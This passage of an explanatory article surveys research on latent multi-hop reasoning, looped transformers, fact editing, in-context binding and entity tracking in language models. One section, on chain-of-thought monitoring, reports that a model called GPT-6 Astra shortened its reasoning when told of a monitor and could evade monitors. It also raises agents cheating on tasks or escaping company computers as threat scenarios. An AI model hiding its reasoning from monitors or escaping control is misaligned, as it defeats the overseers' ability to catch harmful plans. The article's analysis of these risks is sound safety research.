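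Llama could also combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Success with a shared document is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing in one passage can learn a direct link from Russ to Showing, much as it can link "Imagine" to Yoko Ono.

### Facts that models already know

Balesni and colleagues' method does not show how well models combine facts that they learned in the ordinary way. A set of questions from January 2026, which includes the Tesla question, tests this. Each question starts with a fact that is a whole number, such as an age at death, the atomic number of an element or the number of seats in a state legislature. The model must then use that number to identify something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the state at that position in the order of joining the United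 States, or the winner of a prize in the year 1900 plus that number. A question can add a third hop, such as the state's flower or the winner's birthday. Shortcuts are difficult because always giving the most common answer to a type of question would score below 5%, and the facts in each chain have little to do with each other.

The models had to answer at once, with no chain of thought. The best results for three of them were:

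| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Newer releases did not always do better than older ones; Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

The figures for Gemini and Opus come from prompts in which the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. These filler tokens carry no information about Tesla or radon, yet they raised Gemini's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three. Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% on two hops. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. The filler is fixed in advance, so the model cannot use it to write down 86. The filler adds positions rather than layers, and each position passes through all the layers and can hold intermediate results. This probably helps because the model can try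 the same lookup at several positions at once.

Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the test used a prompt that discouraged it and counted an answer as wrong if the service returned any reasoning. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text, which would make its scores too high. The unusual prompt could also have lowered them.

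Models do better when the lookups do not depend on each other. A test proposed in 2023 for future models was to add the atomic number of uranium to the mathematician Euler's age at death, without a chain of thought. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 were right in all 128 attempts. A model can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them. Other questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which requires another lookup after the addition. Across many of these questions, accuracy was 36.0% for Gemini and 7.3% for Opus 4.5.

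Models also do much better when the facts are in the prompt. For the Tesla question, the prompt would include a table of people's ages at death and another of elements' atomic numbers. Given tables like these and several repetitions of the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of those with four hops. It only had to match strings of text, which attention does well. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in retrieving facts from the weights one after another, and less in following the chain.

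### Why small models fail even with the facts in the prompt

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that smaller models can fail even this easier version. He trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, mostly on a trillion tokens of web text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then introduced three more people, each described only as born in the same year as one of the first three. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob in the same year as Ann, the model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

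Almost every model scored within five points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did better, reaching about 50%, and they lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same models answered at least 99% of questions correctly when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, so the difficulty came from the second hop.

The results for Allen-Zhu's models and for Opus 4.5 are compatible because the models are so different. His are base models, trained only to predict web text, and are small compared with commercial models. The amount of training also matters. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as his models, and its close relative Llama 3 could sometimes combine facts in the prompt in Balesni and colleagues' experiment. Allen-Zhu expects larger models to do better, but he argues that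 the skill appears late. A model can do well on standard benchmarks long before it can take two steps at once, and he recommends adding simple examples of such reasoning to the training data early on.

### Why the second fact is out of reach

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer to find out what goes wrong inside the network. They created 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, each linking two entities by one of 200 relations. They trained the network on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers, but left 5% of the facts out of those questions.

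This allowed four tests, depending on which kind of fact came first and which second. In the names of the tests, I stands for a fact that had been part of two-hop training questions and O for a fact that the network had seen only on its own:

| Test | First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Reaches 100% | 100% |
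| OI | Seen only on its own | Used in two-hop training | Improves late in training | 97% |
| IO | Used in two-hop training | Seen only on its own | Near chance | 97% |
| OO | Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance | 84% |

(The last column concerns a modified network.) The ordinary network's success depends on the second fact. In terms of the Tesla question, it could answer even if it had never combined Tesla's age with another fact, but it failed if it had never used "element 86 is radon" as the second step of a question, even though it could answer a direct question about element 86.

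Zhang and colleagues first used the logit lens to check whether the network finds the bridge entity, and saw it emerge by the fifth layer. They then used activation patching to test whether the network represents an entity the same way no matter which fact led to it. In our example, they would replace the vector for 86 that the network forms from "the age at which Tesla died" with the vector for 86 that it forms from another fact. If the network still outputs "radon", the two vectors are interchangeable. Random noise in the same place did damage the answers, which shows that the network was using the vector.

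Early in training, the replacement usually failed, which suggests that the network had memorised answers one by one. Replacements taken from facts used in two-hop training began to work as accuracy on test II rose, and replacements from the other facts began to work later, as accuracy on test OI rose. By the end, the network had a common representation of each bridge entity, so its failures on IO and OO did not come from the first hop.

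The trouble is in the upper layers. When the network learns "the element with atomic number 86 is radon" as a single fact, 86 is in the input, so the lower layers can look up radon by the fifth layer and the upper layers only turn it into output. In the Tesla question, 86 does not emerge until the fifth layer, so the upper layers have to look up radon. They have learned to do this only for facts that served as second hops in training. In support of this account, Zhang and colleagues found that a single linear map, a multiplication by one fixed matrix, could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did for single facts. It fitted two-hop questions much less well, because the upper layers also had to combine the intermediate answer, such as 86, with the relation.

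This account also fits Balesni and colleagues' otherwise puzzling results. Their questions combining two invented facts correspond to test OO. Their questions combining an invented fact with a real second fact correspond to test OI if ordinary text often uses facts about Scala as a second step, which is plausible but unproven. Storing the second facts in higher layers may not have helped because the model still learned them from a name in the input. Balesni and colleagues suspected a mismatch of this kind. A model learns one representation of Hay suited to producing the word "Hay" and another suited to looking up facts about Hay, and the first may not substitute for the second. Wang and Sun blamed a similar mismatch for the reversal curse.

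### Looped networks

If the lower layers store the fact that element 86 is radon, one remedy is to send 86 through them again. A looped transformer applies the same layers more than once, using the output of the first pass as the input to the second. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper four layers of their network the same weights as the lower four. The looped network succeeded on all four tests (last column of the table), including those where the second fact had never been a second hop. With ordinary-language questions built from the Wikidata database, looped networks scored between 62% and 79% on IO and OO.

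Sharing weights forces the network to represent an entity in the same form whether it comes from the input or from an earlier step. Zhang and colleagues compared the vector for the bridge entity in the fifth layer with the vector for the same entity in the first layer when it was part of the input. The similarity was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped network, where 0 means no similarity and 1 means the same direction. They also improved results on IO and OO without loops by giving the upper layers extra training on single facts in the form of internal vectors, but this requires an additional stage of training.

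It is less clear that looping would be enough in a real language model. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies of two-hop questions usually train a network to predict only the answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. They wrote their facts as short sentences, so our example would become "Tesla 's age-at-death 's element is radon". They showed the network two-hop sentences about one group of 500 entities, then tested it on a second group, about which it had seen only single facts.

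In this setting, a plain looped transformer answered almost none of the test questions, even when trained only on the answers. One reason may be that it had less practice with two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues' network trained on about seven for each individual fact, while Zhang and Chen's trained on two for each fact about the first group. To address the failure, Zhang and Chen designed a family of looped networks called Baton. Between the two passes, a Baton network converts its best guess at the bridge entity into the vector it would use if that word were in the input. When trained only on answers, two of the three Baton designs got 98% or more of the test questions right. When Zhang and Chen passed on the internal vector without converting it, accuracy fell to about 2%, even though the network still found the right bridge entity. This is strong evidence that the form of the bridge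 entity matters.

Training on every token lowered accuracy, to zero in the simplest Baton design. This happened because the network in the example has to work out 86 just before the word "element", where its training rewards it for predicting "element". The most successful design avoids this conflict by working out the bridge entity in a separate stream that has no word to predict. Its accuracy rose to an average peak of 78% over six training runs and then fell to 49%, with final results between 14% and 86%.

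During the decline, the network still answered every question about a single fact and usually still found the bridge entity. Even when Zhang and Chen inserted the correct bridge entity by hand, accuracy rose by at most 18 points, so the network was losing its ability to make the second hop. They could not explain how this happened. In one version of the training, the decline disappeared when they trained the network to predict only the answer in two-hop sentences, so learning to predict the other words seems to interfere with two-hop reasoning. These results come from very small networks and one sentence format, and larger models trained on more varied text may behave differently.

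### GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, also called recurrent depth, and that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping. Astra is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at answering multi-hop questions without a chain of thought.

One series of questions shows how far this goes. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor has given his name to a city's airport. The shortest version names the city, Belgrade. Longer versions describe Belgrade as the last capital down the Danube, then the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and then Ulm as the place where Einstein was born. Each description adds a hop:

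| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts, and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning tokens for any of them. The questions were new, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, though they might still skip some steps. The set has only 24 questions, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one. Astra's limit seems to be about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra is also better at mathematics without written steps. Early estimates suggest it can solve problems that take a person about 30 minutes, compared with two to three minutes for earlier models.

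Whether the loop is responsible is in dispute. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that depth is only part of the explanation. A second pass through the same layers would let Astra use any fact stored in them again, whereas a deeper ordinary network would need a second copy of each fact. This is a reason to suspect the loop, but not proof. Comparing Astra with the same model without a loop would settle the question.

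### What this means for monitoring chains of thought

AI companies monitor chains of thought to catch models that plan something harmful. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even the most advanced models have to write down intermediate results to solve a complex problem. If a model can't name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death without first writing "86", it is unlikely to work out a complicated deception without leaving some trace in the text. Monitoring becomes less reliable as models become able to do more hops without writing them down.

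OpenAI's tests found a change of this kind. Gizmodo quotes the document released with Astra as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In one evaluation, the model shortened its chain of thought disproportionately when told about a monitor. In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledges that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but says the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. It also says Astra is less likely overall than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes like this one.

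According to 华尔街见闻, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka doubts that looping hides the reasoning. He thinks stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less often, and he sees no evidence that the design caused the drop in monitorability. He may be right about the cause, but a step missing from the text is about as hard to monitor either way.

It is hard to say how many unwritten hops would be dangerous. Questions about radon probably understate the risk in one respect, because they depend on facts in the weights. Balesni and colleagues point out that an AI agent planning to cheat on a task may have most of the relevant facts in front of it, in its instructions and files. Opus 4.5 followed three hops without a mistake when it had the facts in front of it. But a plan to escape from a company's computers would involve far more dependent steps than any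 model has managed without writing them out. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing the monitoring itself, by giving agents harmful tasks and checking whether a monitor that reads their chains of thought catches them.

### Why editing one fact often leaves its consequences unchanged

Developers sometimes want to correct a single fact in a model without retraining it. Editing methods do this by adjusting a small part of the weights until the model gives the new answer. The edit often changes the answer to the direct question but not the answers to questions that depend on it. For example, if someone edits a model to say that Tesla died at 79, the model may still answer "radon" when asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, even though element 79 is gold.

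The research on two-hop questions suggests several reasons why editing a fact may not change the answers that depend on it. If the model has a direct link from the question to the answer, as Khandelwal and Pavlick's model seemed to have for films and the birth years of their directors, it never uses the edited fact. An edit to the second fact can fail for a different reason. Suppose that chemists renamed radon and a developer changed the name that the model gives for element 86. An ordinary transformer uses its lower layers to answer the direct question, but its upper layers may hold a separate copy of the fact for use as a second hop. If the edit changed only the lower copy, the model would still answer the Tesla question with the old name.

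Even where no old copy interferes, an edited fact resembles the invented facts in Balesni and colleagues' experiment, because the model has learned it in isolation and has not practiced combining it with others. Their results suggest that a model will sometimes combine a new first fact with an old second one, but will not combine two new facts unless it writes out the steps. Once an edited model has written "79", it can find gold with an ordinary one-hop lookup. Putting the corrected fact in the prompt should also help, since models combine facts more reliably there. Anyone who edits a model's weights should therefore test the edit, without a chain of thought, on questions that use the fact as a first hop and as a second hop, because the model can answer the direct question correctly and still give the old answer to both of the others.

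## Keeping track of who has what within a text

When a prompt supplies the facts, a model does not have to recall them from its weights, but it still has to avoid mixing them up. For example, to answer "Who has the tea?" after reading "Ann has the pie, Bob has the tea", the model has to represent which person has which item. A list of the two people and two items would not be enough, because the same list would fit a text in which Ann has the tea. Researchers call this the binding problem. It arises whenever a text mentions two or more things of the same kind, including when a model has to remember which instruction came from whom.

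### Why adding vectors loses the pairing

The simplest way to turn several word vectors into one vector for the whole sentence is to add them. Suppose each vector has only two numbers:

Ann = (1, 0), Bob = (0, 1), pie = (2, 1), tea = (−1, 2)

The sum for "Ann has the pie, Bob has the tea" is (2, 4). If Ann and Bob swap items, the sum is still (2, 4), because the order of addition doesn't matter. Longer vectors have the same problem.

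Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, from 1990, solve it by multiplying before adding. As *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the method describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In a fraction, for example, the number 3 may fill the role of numerator. In our sentence, we can treat each person as a role and that person's item as the filler. The tensor product of a filler and a role is a small grid that contains every number of the filler multiplied by every number of the role. Adding the grids for the two pairs gives:

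| | Pie × Ann | Tea × Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 0 | 0, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Second row | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |

If Ann has the tea and Bob the pie, the rows of the sum are instead (−1, 2) and (2, 1), so the grid preserves the pairing. To find out what Bob has in the original grid, whose rows are (2, −1) and (1, 2), we multiply the grid by Bob's vector. This gives the second column, (−1, 2), which is the vector for tea. To find out who has the tea, we multiply the same grid from the other side. Adding −1 times the first row to 2 times the second gives (0, 5), which is five times Bob's vector.

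For any number of pairs, with filler vectors f and role vectors r, the representation is

M = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃ + …

where ⊗ stands for the tensor product. Multiplying by a role vector recovers its filler perfectly if the role vectors are at right angles to each other, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes. If Ann's and Bob's vectors overlapped, the answer for Bob would contain a little of Ann's pie. Special read-out vectors can remove this interference, but according to *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), they are only guaranteed to exist if no role vector is a combination of the others. With two numbers per vector, that leaves room for just two people. Longer vectors have room for more, but the grid grows quickly: a role and a filler of 1,000 numbers each need a grid of a million.

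Smolensky's method shows that a network can represent pairings, but not that trained networks do it this way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* presents evidence that tensor products can approximate the internal states of trained networks. *Attention as Binding* (2025) finds a looser version of this pairing in attention, where the keys act as roles and the content that attention passes on acts as the fillers. A transformer also has an easier task than our example suggests, because it keeps a separate vector for each token and does not have to fit the whole sentence into one.

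### Binding IDs

In 2023, researchers found a simple method of binding inside language models. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked for the name of Bob's city. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they called a binding ID, to the vectors of each name and its country. Alice and France get the tag for the first pair, and Bob and Thailand get the tag for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. At the country in pair k, the vector is then

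(vector for the country) + (tag for pair k)

and the vector at the name has the same form. Addition is enough here because the two pairs stay in separate vectors.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the tags while leaving the words alone. They first averaged the difference between the vectors at the second country and at the first over 500 samples. The particular countries average out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. They then added this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand". If the model uses the tags, it should now place Alice in Bangkok. For a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights, accuracy according to the original text was:

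| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model give the other person's city almost every time, and swapping both restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags also worked across subjects. Feng and Steinhardt took tags from texts about coloured shapes and used them in a text about three people and their countries. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for the text's own tags and 31% for random ones.

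The tags number the pairs in order, but a tag is not simply a word's position in the text. When the researchers changed the model's information about where the names appeared, its answers stayed nearly the same. However, these experiments used only two or three pairs, and Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

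Numbering the pairs works less well when there are many of them. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on lists of 3 to 20 pairs or triples, and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. For example, a prompt might read, "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

The positional mechanism registers that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the item from the fourth pair. The lexical mechanism uses the name "Tim" to find the item bound to it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea". All three normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers needed a way to make them disagree. They ran the model on a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?", and saved the vector at its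 last token. They then patched this vector into the run on the first prompt. Each mechanism now predicts a different answer:

| Mechanism | What the patched vector carries | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Second pair" | Jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None of these | Nothing that the model uses | Tea |

A model that reads from left to right needs the reflexive mechanism to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet reached "tea", so the vector at "Tim" cannot contain that word. But the vector at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". When "tea" appears in the question, the model uses this pointer to find the name.

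An answer of "pie" could also mean that the patched vector already contained the answer itself. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the usual layer, but it did when they patched the next one. The vector in the earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt.

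With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the model tracked position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each pick out a single group, but they fail if the word they refer to is missing. Models rely mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last in its group and on the reflexive mechanism when it comes first.

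Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined these findings in a formula that predicts the model's answers. The formula scores each group using a bell curve centred on the position that the positional mechanism indicates, and the curve is wider when that position is in the middle of the list. It then adds points to the groups that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. For a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

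The positional mechanism's influence in the middle of the list declined as the number of groups rose from 3 to 20. A longer list also makes a longer text, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until all the texts were the same length. The results changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. This may help to explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long prompt. But these experiments measure which mechanism prevails when researchers make the mechanisms disagree. In ordinary text the mechanisms agree, so imprecise positional information need not lead to a wrong answer.

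### Heads that turn words into variables

A model that binds a name to an item is still working with particular words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to the variables of algebra. They gave the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. For instance, after "lamp fork lamp" and "sand tree sand", the model should continue "coin leaf" with "coin", because the pattern is ABA. In an ABB pattern, the answer would be "leaf". They chose the words at random, so associations between words could not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

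Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads. Each layer has many heads, which perform attention in parallel. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads connect the third word of an example to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on mainly the matching word's position in the example, and much less which word it was. "Lamp" thus becomes something like "the same as the first word", which is the variable A. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the endings of the earlier examples to predict that the next variable is also A. In the later layers, retrieval heads look up which word is A in the unfinished example and produce "coin".

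To check that the early heads pass on a variable, the researchers compared examples such as "lamp fork lamp" and "fork lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but the word is A in the first and B in the second. Patching the vector at the final "lamp" from one prompt into the other shifted the model's answer towards the other pattern, which would not happen if the vector represented only the word. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Switching off less important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all of them were disabled.

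The variables are not completely abstract, since the heads' outputs retain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why models reason better about some subjects than others. They also see their results as partial support for Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network solved the task by developing a form of symbol processing. But the only relation in this task is sameness, so the experiment does not show whether the model handles relations such as "parent of" in a similar way.

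### The training that produces variables

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on these patterns to find out when variables appear. They measured the average vector at the third word of ABA examples and of ABB examples, then swapped the two in new prompts. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts where the network then gives the answer that fits the other pattern. A high flip rate means the network uses a representation of the role that doesn't depend on the word filling it.

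More varied training data raised the flip rate in four different ways:

| What varied | Least varied training | Flip rate | More varied training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Different words | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Words that always had the same role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

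The networks trained on 200 examples could not solve new prompts at all, so their lack of variables is unsurprising. The third row is more informative. Half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could learn each word's usual role and ignore the pattern. These networks scored near 100% on prompts like those they had trained on. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with a larger vocabulary still succeeded, perhaps because a shortcut that requires memorising every word is harder to learn when there are more words.

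During training, some networks with small vocabularies first solved the task without variables and developed them only long after their accuracy had levelled off. Their test scores would have been much the same with either method.

The design of the network mattered far less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that might help with symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. A plain network without attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 training steps to reach top accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. They found a similar pattern in a binding task, where the network had to complete "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" with "tall". Binding IDs appeared in both kinds of network. The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% as more words became tied to one role.

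Ordinary text is much more varied than any of these data sets, so it is plausible that large models develop variables for the same reason. However, the small networks reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found in Llama. They developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the pattern differently, without the other two groups of heads.

### Relations or places in a list

A tag that means "second pair" doesn't encode which relation links the two items, such as having, loving or living in. The same tag would work for a list of names and locker numbers. Binding IDs therefore show that a model can track who goes with what, which is necessary but not sufficient for representing a relation. A better test uses a text in which each person stands in two different relations.

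*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts that give each person's city of birth and current city. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. A tag that identified only Jose could not distinguish Austin from Berlin. In Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion weights, the vectors at the city names varied mainly in two directions, one for the person and one for the relation, forming a grid with a cell for each combination.

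The models used this grid. The prompt asked for the city that is to Jose as Perm is to Sean, and the right answer was Berlin. Shifting the vector for "Perm" in the question along the relation direction made the model favour the city in the neighbouring cell, while disturbing the vectors in random directions had little or no effect on accuracy. This is good evidence that the models represent the relation separately from the person. But Dai and colleagues numbered the people and relations by the order in which the text introduced them. A cell for "second person, second relation" is enough to find Berlin, but the numbering doesn't capture the fact that a person can move house but cannot change birthplace.

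Some questions also require a model to consider two entities together. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models keep information about the current and previous entities at the same token, but that the models it tested could use the information about the previous entity only in limited ways. Newer frontier models can answer a question that requires information about both entities, which suggests that they have better binding mechanisms.

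Binding also becomes less reliable as the number of pairs grows. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs it took for a model's recall to fall halfway to chance. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion weights, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Distance from the question can also matter. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model with 3 billion weights answered none of 400 questions correctly when the relevant pair was far back in the text, and 399 when the prompt repeated the pair near the question. In the hardest versions of these tasks, models usually gave another candidate from the text instead of declining to answer.

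These mechanisms do more than record word positions. Lexical retrieval relies on names, symbol abstraction heads respond to whether items are the same, and the grid separates one relation from another. But most of the evidence concerns looking up a pair that the text states outright, whereas a model of a situation should also update when the situation changes.

### When objects move between boxes

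*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts about objects in seven boxes. Each text first lists what is in each box, such as a peach in Box 1. It then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and the model has to identify what Box 1 contains. A person might keep a list of the boxes and update it after each instruction.

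Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vector at the last token before the answer in CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion weights. If the model had kept a full list, a classifier should have been able to identify which box each mentioned object was in, but these classifiers were right less than 30% of the time, where guessing would give about 12%. Classifiers that predicted only whether an object was in the box in question reached almost 90%, where guessing would give 50%. The model seems to gather what the text says about that box after reading the question, rather than keep a full list beforehand. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) gives a similar account of texts in which two things swap places. The model changes the affected bindings without building an updated picture of the whole scene.

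This method has a flaw when an object leaves a box. The model marks the object as removed, and the mark makes the object a less likely answer for every box. In the original test each object existed only once, so the flaw never caused an error. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would, and wrote 300 texts for each. The models wrongly left out the object at these rates:

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
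|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes "the hat" from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in both Box 0 and Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a questionable test, because a reader might assume that the text gave the wrong box number. The second is a clearer test, since removing one pill should not affect the other. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark from the model's internal state, the missing pill reappeared in almost three quarters of the failures. The larger model made almost no errors in the third situation, so at least some of these errors become rarer with size.

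Models do much better on short stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested people and models on stories in which someone tidies a room and moves things between a bag, a basket, a box and a drawer. When people had to write down where an object ended up, their accuracy fell from 87.2% with one object to 65.0% with three. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, stayed close to 100% even with four objects. Replacing "postcard" with an invented word such as "pothlard", or with something as unlikely as a volcano, changed the models' accuracy by no more than three points, so their accuracy did not come from associations between objects and their usual containers.

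The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, apparently from memory, while a model can attend to every word of the story as it answers. The stories are also easier to solve by lookup than the texts about boxes. In Drożdż and Heilbron's examples, the last sentence in which an object is moved names the container where it ends up, so a model only has to find that sentence, which is the kind of retrieval that Tang and colleagues observed.

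CodeLlama also stored a more precise mark that recorded which box an object had been removed from. The model did not appear to use this mark, which faded as the number of instructions grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought helps with such problems because it breaks the text into shorter stretches, so the marks do not have to last as long.

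## Analogies with invented alphabets: relations against surface resemblance

Tracking who has the tea requires a model to connect particular people with particular things, while an analogy requires it to recognise the same relation between different things. "The hydrogen atom is like our solar system" works as an analogy because the electron goes around the nucleus as a planet goes around the sun, even though an atom looks nothing like a solar system. Analogies are useful for testing models because a researcher can change everything about a problem except its relations.

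### Structure-mapping theory

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, described an analogy as a mapping from a familiar domain, the base, to another domain, the target. She distinguished attributes, which describe one thing, such as YELLOW(sun), from relations, which connect two or more things, such as REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). To interpret a comparison of the atom to the solar system, a person pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, drops attributes such as the sun's yellow color, and tries to carry the relations across.

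The number of shared features matters little to the quality of an analogy. "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Gentner called a match "mere appearance" when two things share attributes but no relations, as a sunflower and the sun do.

Some relations do not carry over either. The sun is hotter than the planets and also more massive, but only the difference in mass has a counterpart in the atom. Gentner explained this with her systematicity principle, which states that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. In the solar system, the connections are

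F = G × m₁ × m₂ / R² = m₁ × a₁ = m₂ × a₂

where F is the force between planet and sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, a₁ and a₂ their accelerations, R the distance between them and G a constant. The same force acts on both, so the lighter body accelerates more, which is why the planet goes around the sun and not the other way round. Similar equations hold for the atom, with electric charges in place of the masses in the formula for the force. Temperature appears in neither set, so "hotter than" stays behind. A person doesn't need to know the equations to sense that mass, force and motion belong together.

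Relations can also hold between relations. "The sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve" links two simpler statements causally, and Gentner called such links higher-order relations. Her rules depend only on this structure, not on the subject matter. They describe how people interpret an analogy once they have one, but not how they find it. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, notes early evidence that people tend to recall past cases by their surface features, though later researchers disputed it.

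### One problem in two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter strings as a simple setting for studying analogies. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? The usual answer is ijl. Both strings consist of three consecutive letters, with a, b and c corresponding to i, j and k. The change replaces the last letter with its successor in the alphabet, so k becomes l. Another possible rule is "replace the last letter with d", which gives ijd. This rule also fits the example, but it uses the specific letter d rather than the relation between c and d.

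A language model has read the alphabet countless times and may have read problems like this one. To make such experience less useful, researchers give the solver a shuffled alphabet:

First half: x y l k w b f z t n j r q

Second half: a h v g m u o p d i c s e

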